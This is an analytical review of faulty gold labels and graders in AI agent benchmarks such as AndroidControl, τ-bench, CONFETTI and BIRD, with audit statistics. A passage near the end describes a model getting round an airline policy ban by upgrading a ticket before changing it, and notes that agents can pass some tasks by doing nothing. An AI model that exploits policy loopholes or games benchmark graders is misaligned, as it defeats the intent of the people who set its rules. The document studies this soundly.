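They replaced this with a rule that finds the smallest screen element containing g and accepts any click inside its bounding box. According to the paper, the tolerance τ in the original rule is often zero. It can hardly have been zero here, because agents would have had to hit the annotator's exact pixel, yet they located between 57 and 78 percent of targets under that rule.

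The second change concerned the tasks themselves, and had three steps:

1. Leung and colleagues ran three agents (Qwen3-VL-235B, InfiGUI-R1 and GUI-R1) and set aside the samples that all three failed, on the theory that a fault in the sample was likelier than a failure by every agent.
2. A language model read each of these samples along with the agents' failed attempts. It named a cause and proposed a new instruction or a new gold label.
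3. Human experts checked a random sample of the proposals. The description of this step gives neither the size of the sample nor how often the experts disagreed with the model.

The paper has an example of each kind of fault. In a cooking app, the task was to look for a venison goulash recipe, and the gold action was to type the text. An agent that tapped the search bar first failed, but the new label accepts either action. In an art app already showing search results for literature, the gold action was a left swipe that achieved nothing, and the new label is a click on a result. The third task was to find inspiration in a particular DeviantArt user's literature artwork, but the instruction gave no hint of where to look. The new instruction is to explore the app's "Daily Deviations" section.

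The researchers scored five agents after each stage, including their own Magma-R1:

| Agent | Original | Boxes only | Boxes and corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0 | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6 | 69.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2 | 71.7 | 76.5 |

The paper defines success as finishing a whole task, but these look like step success rates. Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right type of action on 88.2 percent of steps in the final version, so it seems unlikely that it finished 76.5 percent of tasks that are about five steps long.

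For every agent, the change from points to boxes accounts for more than 60 percent of the rise. This is the best-supported part of the result, because it involves no judgment about which labels are wrong. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-VL-235B, the source of the headline figure. At this stage, the share of steps on which it chose the right type of action jumped from 67.3 to 82.9 percent, while its accuracy in locating targets rose by only 1.6 points. A new rule for the position of clicks shouldn't affect whether an agent clicks or scrolls, so something else must have changed between the two runs. For the four smaller models, the share of correct action types changed by about two points or less, so their gains of 7 to 12 points are more plausibly due to the boxes.

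The corrected tasks added another 3 to 6 points, but the method favoured a rise. The reviewer examined only samples that all three filter agents had failed, so their scores on those samples could go up but not down, even if a correction was wrong. If an agent had passed by matching a faulty label, the label stayed. Leung and colleagues then reported the filter agents' scores on the corrected set as a measure of the agents' true ability. The reviewer had also seen the agents' failed attempts, which may have made it more likely to accept them. Magma-R1 wasn't part of the filter, but its training data came from the corrected benchmark, so it isn't a neutral check either.

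Some of the corrections also made the task easier. If an agent finds the artwork after reading "Daily Deviations" in its instructions, that does not show its earlier attempt was right.

The paper is unclear about how much of AndroidControl was faulty before correction. Its introduction says about 30 percent of the benchmark, but a later passage gives shares of samples that add up to 70 percent: 37.63 percent with a wrong label, 24.13 percent with an unclear task and 8.12 percent with several valid actions. With boxes, Qwen3-VL-235B failed 28.3 percent of steps, so all three agents can't have failed more than that share in common. Most likely, the reviewer examined those shared failures, a little under 30 percent of the benchmark, and found fault with 70 percent of them, or about 20 percent of the whole. If so, Qwen3-VL-235B, which gained only 4.8 points from the corrections, still failed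 about three quarters of the steps whose label or instruction had been faulty.

Other agents scored well above 60 percent. Five months earlier, *ScaleTrack* (2025) had reported a step success rate of 77.9 percent on the uncorrected high-level test. Qu and colleagues later measured 79.4 percent for UI-TARS-72B, an agent trained specifically to operate screens, though they left out the steps that open an app. In the same tests, several general-purpose models scored around 60 percent. The rise from 60 to 75 percent is therefore specific to certain models and a certain click rule, and scores on the uncorrected benchmark already separated stronger agents from weaker ones.

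### Why recorded steps are still in use

Live testing is difficult. Zheng and colleagues had to use only tasks that need no login, and a person watched every run in case the agent placed an order or changed a profile. Pan and colleagues had to repair 18 of their tasks within three months. Chai and colleagues wanted to test SphAgent on AndroidWorld, a live phone benchmark, but couldn't deploy the model for it. Recordings avoid these problems, and every agent sees the same screens.

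Recordings also yield many more graded decisions. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a faster way for web agents to choose actions, grading 6,046 steps from Mind2Web but only 174 live tasks from WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites. With their smaller model, the new method raised step success on unfamiliar Mind2Web websites from 40.9 to 44.0 percent. It raised WebArena success from 12.5 to 13.8 percent, a difference of about two tasks. But offline scores can also disagree with each other. The same setting lowered step success by one to two points on GUIAct, another set of recorded web tasks.

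Newer recordings avoid some of the old faults. Qu and colleagues built HyperTrack, a set of 16,080 tasks in 674 Chinese apps, and had annotators draw the bounding box of every element they clicked, so there is no need to choose between points and boxes. Typed text must still match exactly. Gan and colleagues show the agent at most 64 elements per step, made up of the accepted ones and a random selection of others. An agent that would have preferred the search bar may not find it among the choices. This probably prevents some false negatives but makes the test easier.

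Qu and colleagues identify two assumptions behind all grading against recorded actions: that the agent stays on the recorded route, and that a history of someone else's actions is a fair substitute for its own. To relax the second, they put the agent's own action and reasoning into the history for later steps whenever its action matched the recorded one. The average score of each of the eight models they tested this way rose, by between 0.05 and 3.7 points, so using someone else's history had slightly lowered their scores. The first assumption remains, so an agent that takes a different valid route still fails the step.

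They also compared recorded-step scores with success on AndroidWorld for six models. Models that matched more recorded steps tended to complete more live tasks, and the relationship was stronger when scoring used the agent's own history. Live benchmarks also misgrade some runs, so AndroidWorld is an imperfect measure. Six models is also a small sample, and a correlation across models of very different strength says little about which of two similar models is better.

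## What mistakes do the gold labels contain?

Someone has to decide in advance what counts as a correct result, both for agents that work from recorded screens and for those on a live system. In each task of τ-bench, Sierra's customer service benchmark, a language model plays an airline or retail customer from a written scenario, while the agent works with a policy document and tools that read and change a database. Annotators wrote the gold label for each task as a list of the tool calls a correct agent would make. According to OpenRouter's leaderboard page *τ²-Bench*, the grader runs those calls on a fresh copy of the database and checks that the agent's copy ends up identical. If the annotator's calls change the wrong booking, an agent that changes the right one will fail.

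For their paper *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task. Their appendix describes 24 corrections to airline labels and 18 to retail labels. τ²-bench had reused both sets of tasks and contained the same mistakes.

### Labels that contradict the customer or the policy

In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a product for the cheapest version available. The gold call exchanges item 8069050545 for itself, but the shop's policy allows an exchange only for a different option of the same product. The corrected label exchanges it for item 3609437808. The labels for an e-reader and a pair of boots contain the same error.

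Some airline labels contain a single wrong detail. One customer wants to pay for baggage with the gift card that has the smallest balance, but the label has the charge on a different card. Another customer has several travel certificates, and the airline accepts only one per reservation, so the agent has to split the trip into three bookings. The label lists Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson on two of them, but the customer's instructions name Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson, so an agent could pass only by booking seats for the wrong people.

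Other labels contain the wrong actions. Three record no change to the database, although the customers should have received a cancellation, new travel dates and a new ticket. Five include a cancellation before the agent has checked that the policy allows it or the customer has chosen to go ahead.

The best-known airline error concerns compensation. A customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking, and the gold label requires the agent to send a $150 certificate. Cuadron and colleagues call this a plain violation of the policy, which allows a certificate only after a change or cancellation. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, is less sure. The policy tells the agent to offer a certificate "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling", and Cao thinks the annotator may have read this clause more leniently. Cao examined 12 runs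 on each of two tasks with such labels. Agents nearly always treated the clause as a condition and withheld the certificate, so they passed only one of the 24 runs.

*PolicyBank* (2026) accepts that labels that contradict the written policy are annotation errors in an ordinary benchmark, but for its own experiments it assumes that the label shows what the company wants and that the written policy is wrong. An airline might plausibly want to compensate customers who keep their bookings, but a shop is much less likely to want to exchange a product for the same product. In either case, an agent that has only the written policy can't be expected to guess that the company wants something else.

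At least one of the corrections also looks doubtful. In that task, a customer claims that someone at the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the original label, the agent only looks up the reservation, and the correction adds the cancellation. According to the appendix, the policy is that agents should verify the booking and then attempt the cancellation. But according to Cao, the policy also includes a warning that the airline's tools don't check whether a cancellation is allowed, so the attempt would probably succeed even if nobody had approved it. The original label was better unless the policy lets agents take a customer's word that a cancellation was approved.

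### Requests with more than one right answer

Cuadron and colleagues counted underspecified tasks separately and found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In a typical case, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them, although nothing recorded in the task is false. If the agent asks which card to use, the simulated customer has to make up an answer because its scenario doesn't include one.

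This especially distorts measures of reliability. τ-bench popularised pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row. Suppose the simulated customer names the accepted card half the time. An agent that makes no mistakes then passes half its attempts, but has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing five in a row. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks had caused pass^5 to understate what the best agents can do by nearly 50 percent.

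Cuadron and colleagues fixed many of these tasks by adding the missing detail to the customer's instructions. For others, they changed the label to accept more than one outcome, such as a booking with either no checked bags or three free ones, or either of two flight options that count as the second cheapest.

### Did τ-bench accept only one order of actions?

Several corrections concern the order of the gold calls. In one airline task, the customer wants to move reservation FQ8APE from basic economy to economy, change the passenger and add three bags. The label lists the calls in that order. Cuadron and colleagues write that this "unfairly penalizes correct agent behavior", and they add other permitted orders.

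That complaint seems mistaken. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the original τ-bench also checked the final database and, in some tasks, any required text. Three independent changes to a reservation produce the same final database in any order. OpenRouter reports a run of this task in which GPT-5.1 changed the passenger, then the cabin, then the bags, and passed.

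The same applies to corrections that remove an unnecessary flight search or calculation from the gold calls, since neither changes the database. About eight of the 18 retail corrections are of these two kinds. They would matter to someone who had agents imitate the gold calls, but they shouldn't alter a τ-bench score.

### Scores before and after correction

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults limited scores to roughly 70 percent on the airline tasks and 92 percent on the retail tasks, but they don't show the calculation. The retail figure is plausible, because the ten corrections that affect the end state amount to 9 percent of the tasks. About 21 of the airline corrections affect the end state, or 42 percent of the tasks, which would suggest a ceiling lower than 70 percent. A correct agent can still pass some of those tasks by luck, for example by choosing the number of bags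 in the label when the customer would accept any number.

Such a ceiling applies only to an agent that is always right, because an agent whose mistakes match the errors in the labels can score above it.

The researchers then ran three models on the original tasks and on the corrected ones, which they call τ-bench Verified. SABER is also the name of a safeguard they designed, which asks the customer to confirm before the agent changes anything. These are the average percentages over three runs without it:

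| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

After correction, GPT-5 moves from last to first of the three models on the airline tasks. The original order was weak evidence because only six points, or three tasks out of 50, separated first from last. The corrected scores span 20 points, so the faulty tasks had hidden much of the difference between the models.

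If the corrected scores are close to the true success rates and false positives are rare, the original benchmark marked about 43 percent of GPT-5's correct attempts as failures, along with 29 percent of Claude's and 16 percent of Qwen3's. False positives may not be rare, though, because some labels count policy violations as correct.

It is also impossible to say how much of the rise comes from better labels, because Cuadron and colleagues clarified the customers' instructions at the same time, which can make a task easier as well as fairer. If wrong labels alone had capped airline scores at 70 percent, correcting them could have added at most 30 points. GPT-5 gained 33.6, so at least part of its gain must have come from something else, either the new instructions or chance. The corrected percentages also fit 49 airline tasks better than 50, so one task may have dropped out, but that could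 account for only a point or two.

The faults also affected conclusions about the safeguard. It raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones, possibly because asking the customer to confirm brings out details that the original instructions left vague. Qwen3's gain instead rose from 14.0 points on the original tasks to 19.7 on the corrected ones. Testing the safeguard only on the original benchmark would therefore have misidentified the model it helps most.

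Cao found a similar pattern in τ²-bench with a different set of models. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on a point that the policy leaves open. GPT-5 passed 32.1 percent of its runs on those tasks and 64.5 percent on the others. Kimi-K2-Thinking passed 42.9 and 48.3 percent, and Mistral-Large-3 passed 35.7 and 40.7 percent. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were merely difficult, the pass rate of the strongest model, GPT-5, should have dropped the least. That doesn't quite follow, because tasks hard enough that every model fails them would also lower the strongest model's pass rate the most. The three models passed 9, 12 and 10 of their 28 runs each on the seven tasks, which is too few to separate the two explanations. Cao found the unclear clauses by reading the policy before looking at any runs, but picked the seven tasks from those with at least one failed run, which by itself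 would tend to lower their average pass rate.

### Two ways to repair the benchmark

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard for all 50 airline tasks, warns that 24 of them have known problems. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* excludes those tasks and ranks agents on the other 26. The problems include wrong passenger details, labels that contradict the policy, ambiguous descriptions, and past travel dates that make the requested action impossible. The highest accuracy is 58.8 percent on the full set and 83.1 percent on the smaller one, but the excluded tasks may also have been harder than average for reasons unrelated to their faults. Removing tasks avoids arguments over the right labels, but with only 26 left, each task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points.

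Sierra edited the tasks instead. According to Barres, who led the work on τ²-bench, τ³-bench was released on 18 March 2026. Sierra's *τ-Bench*, the official code repository, reports more than 75 task fixes. These remove incorrect expected actions, clarify instructions, correct impossible constraints and specify what the customer should do if a first request fails. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the release announcement, credits the Amazon audit and contributions from others, including Anthropic.

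Cao counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks in the new version, including all seven that depend on a point the policy leaves open. If the two selections had been independent, all seven would have been among the 29 only 1.6 percent of the time. This overlap is reassuring about those seven tasks. The agreement between the larger audits is less informative, because Sierra and Princeton both drew on work by Cuadron and colleagues.

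Each of Sierra's fixes to the seven tasks changes either the customer's instructions or the gold actions. Sierra did not change the policy, so anyone who writes a new airline task can run into the same unclear clauses. Cao found 15 unclear points in the airline policy, and the current tasks involve only some of them. The retail policy has two, but the tools prevent them from causing trouble. For instance, the policy is vague about further modifications to an order that an agent has already modified, but the first modification changes the order's status, and the tools then reject any more.

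Models still don't get perfect scores on repaired airline tasks. OpenRouter, whose data feed calls its airline benchmark "verified", reported a top score of 80.0 percent on 20 November 2026, with more than 25 entries within four points of it. The close scores could mean that these models share a weakness or that some remaining tasks are still faulty.

### Wrong labels for single calls

τ-bench labels are hard to write because each one depends on a policy and a long conversation. But annotators also make mistakes when they have to record only the next call. CONFETTI is a set of 109 conversations in which people acted out requests to an assistant, divided into 506 turns. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, needed reliable labels to train a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to make the right tool call. With GPT-5 flagging suspicious labels and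 a person ruling on each, they corrected 71 of the 506, or 14 percent.

Twenty-one labels call the right function with a wrong value. For example, one user asks for the balance of a savings account, and the label gives the number of the checking account. Another 14 labels call the wrong function. One of them fetches general information about an insurance policy when the user wants to know what the policy covers. Seven labels have the wrong text. In one, the user dictates the subject line "white elephant RSVP", but the label has "Secret Santa RSVP". The remaining errors include invalid formats, skipped steps and wrong times. For example, one label converts a 4:20 p.m. Eastern appointment to 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20.

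Agarwal and colleagues also changed what the user says in 86 turns, nearly always to add a missing year. For example, a user might ask for a flight on 25 December when the date in the label is 25 December 2023. In such cases they kept the label and added the year to the request, which is reasonable because any year would do as long as the agent could know it. Some turns needed both kinds of change, so they modified 138 turns in all, or 27 percent of the benchmark.

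Correct labels still need a suitable comparison rule. When Agarwal and colleagues graded GPT-5.3-chat's CONFETTI answers with the BFCL checker, none passed. Their own checker, which accepts reordered lists and omitted defaults and can compare nested values, passed 53 percent of the same answers. On BFCL's own single-turn tasks, the two checkers disagreed on only 73 of 2,351 answers. A checker that works tolerably on the labels written for it can therefore fail completely on another benchmark's labels.

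### Why wrong labels go unnoticed

τ-bench had been in wide use for more than a year before the Amazon audit. Model developers published scores on it, and a score such as 45 percent doesn't look like a fault in the benchmark. It looks like a model that is bad at airline customer service. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a bare pass or fail can't distinguish the two, and that evaluators have to read the record of what the agent did.

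Even someone who reads the failures may blame the agent, because the grader finds the same kind of difference between the database and the gold end state whether the agent or the label is wrong. When every model fails a task, it's natural to conclude that the task is hard. All 12 runs that Cao examined on one of the certificate tasks failed. After the corrections to CONFETTI, about a third of the turns in a 52-turn test sample were still failed by all eight models that Agarwal and colleagues tried. Those turns may be difficult, or their labels may be wrong in ways that GPT-5 didn't flag.

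The main finding of Cuadron and colleagues is open to the same doubt. They report that each extra or missing call that changes the database cuts an agent's odds of success by up to 96 percent, while an extra or missing lookup hardly matters. They measured this on τ-bench, not the corrected version, by comparing the number of calls with the number in a reference solution. A grader that compares end states will fail most runs with an extra or missing change, whether the agent or the label is at fault, so part of the finding results from how the grader works.

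People examine passes even less than failures. An agent that gives $150 to a customer who isn't entitled to it passes, and nobody has a reason to read that conversation. Labels that wrongly record no action are worse, because an agent can pass by doing nothing. Many tasks have no-action labels, though some of these are correct because the agent should refuse the request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent scores 38 percent on the airline tasks by ending every conversation immediately.

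Princeton's published scores for the airline benchmark allow a rough estimate of how often agents pass faulty tasks. The 13 agents listed for each version average 44 percent on all 50 tasks and 62 percent on the 26 clean ones. If the same 13 agents are in both tables, they passed about 25 percent of their attempts at the 24 faulty tasks. Some of those passes will be deserved, because a vague task can still have a correct label, but an audit of failures alone would not examine any of them.

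### When the agent finds a way round the rule

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had failed a τ²-bench airline task. The customer wanted to change a basic economy flight. The airline's policy forbids this, and the benchmark expected the agent to refuse. But the policy also allows a change of cabin on any reservation, including basic economy. The model's solution was to upgrade the ticket out of basic economy first and then change the flight.

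Anthropic considers this legitimate and writes in its developer guide that the model found a better solution for the customer. The policy permits each of the two steps, which supports that view. The airline doesn't obviously lose either, because the customer pays for the better cabin, and real airlines routinely charge more for changeable tickets. In a similar task, Cuadron and colleagues even give "upgrade to economy before changing" as the policy for basic economy tickets.

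The argument for the label is that a ban on changes means little if an agent can get around it with two permitted calls. Whoever wrote the policy may have intended that a ticket sold as basic economy could not be changed, and the annotator evidently read it that way. A human employee who noticed the gap could ask a supervisor what the airline wants. A company might reasonably prefer an agent that refuses in such cases to one that looks for loopholes, particularly when more is at stake than a fare. Anthropic acknowledged that in other settings, cleverly getting around a constraint could count as gaming the rules.

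Cao calls this a loophole, which differs from a label error in that the gold answer is one of several defensible readings. On that view, neither the model nor an agent that refused should fail. The grader could accept both end states, or the airline's policy could say in one sentence whether an upgraded ticket still counts as basic economy. τ³-bench instead settles the matter separately for each task through the customer's instructions, so Task 32 allows an agent to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, while Task 45 requires it to refuse.

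## How often are verdicts wrong when people re-check them?

A person who reads an agent's trajectory from start to finish can usually tell whether the agent did what the user wanted, though experts may never agree on whether an agent should pass for upgrading a ticket to change the flight. Three audits from 2026 compared such judgments with the benchmarks' own. Two re-checked verdicts, one on tool-calling agents and the other on agents that operate a screen. The third re-checked the gold labels for systems that query databases. The audits report error rates from 15 to 63 percent, but they did not all count the same thing.

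### Four tool-calling benchmarks

For their July 2026 audit, Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 runs, both passes and failures. The experts read the request, the tool calls and outputs, the changes to the environment and the agent's final answer. They disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5 percent. The disagreement rate was 9.8 percent on τ²-bench (11 of 112), 13.5 percent on MCP-Atlas (12 of 89), 20.0 percent on BFCL v4 (40 of 200) and 30.5 percent on LiveMCPBench (29 of 95). MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, which test agents on tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, use language models as judges, so wrong verdicts also occur with graders other than fixed matching rules.

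The paper gives the direction of the errors only for τ²-bench, where eight were false negatives and three were false positives. Almost a tenth of the verdicts were wrong, but because the errors partly cancel, the agent's score was too low by only five runs in 112, or 4.5 points. BFCL's 40 wrong verdicts could have put the score off by anywhere from 0 to 20 points, depending on how many cancelled.

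The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the runs for the audit. The review took 89 hours in total, or 10.8 minutes per run. If all three experts read every trace, each spent less than four minutes per trace on average. The paper calls its τ²-bench sample "Retail", but its main example of a wrong verdict is the $708 answer about flights, so the sample may include airline tasks.

A bigger limitation is that each benchmark was paired with only one agent (Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three). Vaghasiya and colleagues also offer their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which gives them an interest in finding fault with the others. They report that experts agreed with its verdicts on 401 of 420 runs, a higher rate than for any of the four audited benchmarks, but the tasks and agents were different.

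The Tool-Veritas results show why re-checking verdicts for one agent is not enough. Six models attempted the same 70 tasks under the same grader. The number of wrong verdicts, all false negatives, ranged from none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to six for GPT-4o-mini. The grader passed Claude on 66 tasks and MiniMax-M3 on 62, a gap of almost six percentage points, but the experts judged that each had completed 66.

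### Failed runs on the web and the desktop

Dong and colleagues, also in July 2026, took 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled all of them. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 others. The remaining 46 kept the label the two models had agreed on.

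By this procedure, 23 of the 150 fail verdicts were wrong (15.3 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0). Sixteen (10.7 percent) were false negatives and seven (4.7 percent) were broken tasks. A corrected score should count the false negatives as passes and exclude the broken tasks. Another five runs were unclear, and Dong and colleagues did not count them as wrong.

The rates per benchmark were:

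- WorkArena (office tasks on the ServiceNow platform): 0 of 24
- VisualWebArena: 3 of 23, or 13.0 percent
- OSWorld (desktop tasks): 10 of 57, or 17.5 percent
- WebArena: 5 of 23, or 21.7 percent
- AssistantBench: 5 of 23, or 21.7 percent

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate, but all five errors on WebArena were false negatives, while all five on AssistantBench, which sends agents to the live web, were broken tasks, with obstacles such as dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. The samples are small. Using the same method as for the overall interval, the true rate could be from 10 to 42 percent where 5 of 23 verdicts were wrong, and up to 14 percent where none of 24 were.

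The result also depends on who reviews the verdicts. On the 104 trajectories that everyone labelled, one group of people considered 20.2 percent of the fail verdicts wrong and the other 13.5 percent. GPT-5.5 also found 13.5 percent wrong, and Claude 7.7 percent. These 104 include every case on which the models disagreed, so the gap would probably be narrower over the whole sample. Still, the confidence interval accounts only for chance in which trajectories were sampled, and another team of reviewers could have found a different rate.

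### What happens when someone checks the passes

Dong and colleagues did not examine passes, but 93 of their trajectories came from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), for which experts had already reviewed both passes and failures. Six experts labeled 1,302 web trajectories by agents built on four language models. They confirmed 83.8 percent of the passes that the benchmarks' own graders had awarded. But those graders had passed only 55.9 percent of the runs that the experts considered successful, a false-negative rate of 44 percent.

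That figure is compatible with the 15 percent in the later audit, though it looks far worse. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts and 300 succeed. At the rates from *AgentRewardBench*, the grader passes 168 of the successes and 32 of the failures, for a score of 20 percent instead of 30. It records the other 800 attempts as failures, but 132 of them, or 16.5 percent, are actually successes.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that WorkArena's grader recognised 91.9 percent of successful runs, WebArena's 53.8 percent and AssistantBench's 12.5 percent. WorkArena, the highest of the three, is also the benchmark on which Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts.

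The experts' labels also contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert re-read 30 of the better-looking runs that the experts had labelled successful, and rejected eight. In one rejected run, the agent had to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. If the original labels were too generous, some of the graders' apparent false negatives were correct verdicts, and the true false-negative rate is below 44 percent.

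Passing verdicts were more reliable on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 of its tasks, read every run that the test scripts had passed, and found no false positives. Two researchers then reviewed the failures separately, identifying 37 and 35 false negatives. They agreed on 34, so the scripts had lowered the agent's score by about 9.4 percentage points. The agent's success rate was around 56 percent, which means roughly a fifth of its recorded failures were wrong.

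### When the gold label is a database query

A text-to-SQL system turns a question in plain English into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The benchmark runs that query and a gold query on the same database and passes the system if the results match. The gold query corresponds to the gold action, and a mistake in it produces a wrong expected answer.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, a January 2026 audit by Jin, Choi and colleagues, describes an error in BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. One question is what percentage of the trading cards without a power value are in French. Of the 31,053 such cards, 14,892 have a French version, so the answer is 48 percent. The gold query returns 13 percent because it counts a card once for every language in which it exists.

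Their review began with an AI agent, built on OpenAI's o3, that tested each gold query against the database and reported apparent errors. It flagged 274 of the 498 examples in BIRD's "Mini-Dev" set, and the researchers confirmed errors in 228. They then searched other examples for the same mistakes and added errors that a team from Arcwise had found earlier, which brought the total to 263 examples (52.8 percent). In Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark with longer queries, they found errors in 76 of the 121 examples with public gold queries (62.8 percent). Nobody reviewed all the unflagged examples, so more errors may remain.

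To see what the faults do to scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set and found that 48 needed correction. They ran 16 open-source systems on the original version, the corrected version, and a version in which people had repaired only the gold queries. The table shows six of the systems, with the percentage of questions each got right and its rank in brackets.

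| System | Original | Gold queries corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 (1) | 69 (13) | 71 (7) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 (2) | 71 (7) | 69 (11) |
| GSR | 66 (4) | 75 (3) | 68 (13) |
| GenaSQL | 64 (6) | 75 (3) | 81 (1) |
| CHESS | 62 (7) | 80 (1) | 81 (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 (14) | 70 (10) | 75 (5) |

The average over all 16 systems rose from 62.4 to 70.5 percent when the researchers corrected everything, and to 70.4 percent when they corrected only the gold queries. Clearer questions therefore don't explain the rise, though they were a possible explanation for the gains on τ-bench. CHESS replaced Contextual-SQL in first place under both kinds of correction. The largest rank changes were less consistent. GSR fell nine places and MAC-SQL rose nine with everything corrected, but with only the gold queries corrected, GSR rose one place and MAC-SQL rose four.

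The original and corrected rankings were only weakly correlated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.32, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 16 systems, and a true value of 0.7 would not be surprising. An unusual sample of questions probably doesn't explain the low correlation, since the original ranking on these 100 questions was similar to the one on the full development set, with a correlation of 0.85.

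Some systems may have scored higher because they made the same mistakes as the annotators. SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned to write SQL, was one of four systems whose scores fell. On three questions, its result changed from pass to fail although only the gold query had changed. In two of those, both the model and the annotator had failed to remove duplicates from a count.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

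The table below sets out the three main audits and the two studies that also checked passes.

| Audit | What people checked | Who decided | Found wrong | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 496 verdicts on tool-calling runs | Three experts | 92 verdicts (18.5%) | τ²-bench: 8 false negatives, 3 false positives; others not given |
| Dong and colleagues | 150 fail verdicts, web and desktop | Two groups of people, two language models | 23 fail verdicts (15.3%) | 16 false negatives, 7 broken tasks; passes not checked |
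| Jin and colleagues | 498 BIRD and 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples | The researchers, after an AI review | 263 (52.8%) and 76 (62.8%) examples | A wrong label can cause either error |
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 web runs | Six experts | 44% of successes failed; 16% of passes wrong | Mostly false negatives |
| Cui and colleagues | 361 desktop runs | Two researchers | 34 verdicts (9.4%) | All false negatives |

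The 18.5 percent is a share of all verdicts, the 15.3 percent a share of fail verdicts and the 52.8 percent a share of labels, so averaging them would be meaningless. A wrong label leads to a wrong verdict only for some answers. An answer that is wrong by both the old gold query and the new one fails either way.

The error in a benchmark can fairly be described by very different numbers, depending on whether one counts faulty questions, changed verdicts or the shift in average score. Of the 100 BIRD questions, 48 had faults. Correcting them changed about 24 verdicts for the average system, with about 16 failures becoming passes and 8 passes becoming failures. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the average score rose by only 8 points.

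Even auditors of the same benchmark, BIRD, report different error rates. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, drew 200 random examples and found 34 percent wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCI-SQL*, corrected 412 of the 1,534 examples in the development set, or 27 percent. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 161 reference answers wrong, or 10.5 percent.

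Part of the difference comes from how errors are defined. Jin and colleagues count an ambiguous question as an error, while the GPT-5.4 labeller put ambiguous questions in a separate category. Of the 263 faulty examples Jin and colleagues found, 78 have an ambiguity. That leaves at least 185 with some other fault, or 37 percent of the set, which is close to the figure from Zhou and colleagues. Effort must matter too. GPT-5.4 commented on the reference while grading a system's answers, whereas the o3 reviewer ran repeated test queries to look for mistakes.

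The higher rates deserve more weight than the 10.5 percent, because people confirmed the errors individually and could explain them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, two doctoral students reviewed each example independently and two professors settled their disagreements. The students had agreed on 86 percent of a somewhat larger set of examples. BIRD's maintainers published a revised development set in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors in the random sample.

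### What a two-point lead is worth

Suppose agent A scores 70 percent and agent B 68 percent on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Even with a perfect grader, A's ten-task lead would be weak evidence that A is better, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 percentage points if the two agents' results are independent.

If verdicts are wrong at the 18.5 percent rate that Vaghasiya and colleagues found, each agent has about 92 wrong verdicts, nine times the size of A's lead. If 60 of A's are false negatives and 32 are false positives, A completed 350 + 60 − 32 = 378 tasks. If B's are 65 and 27, B also completed 340 + 65 − 27 = 378. With 92 errors each, the lead disappears if B has just five more false negatives than A.

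The result is similar if we count only successes wrongly recorded as failures. If 15 percent of A's recorded failures are wrong, A gains 22.5 tasks on average. B ties with A if 20.3 percent of its own recorded failures are wrong. That gap of about five percentage points is smaller than the gap between the two groups of people who reviewed the same 104 trajectories for Dong and colleagues.

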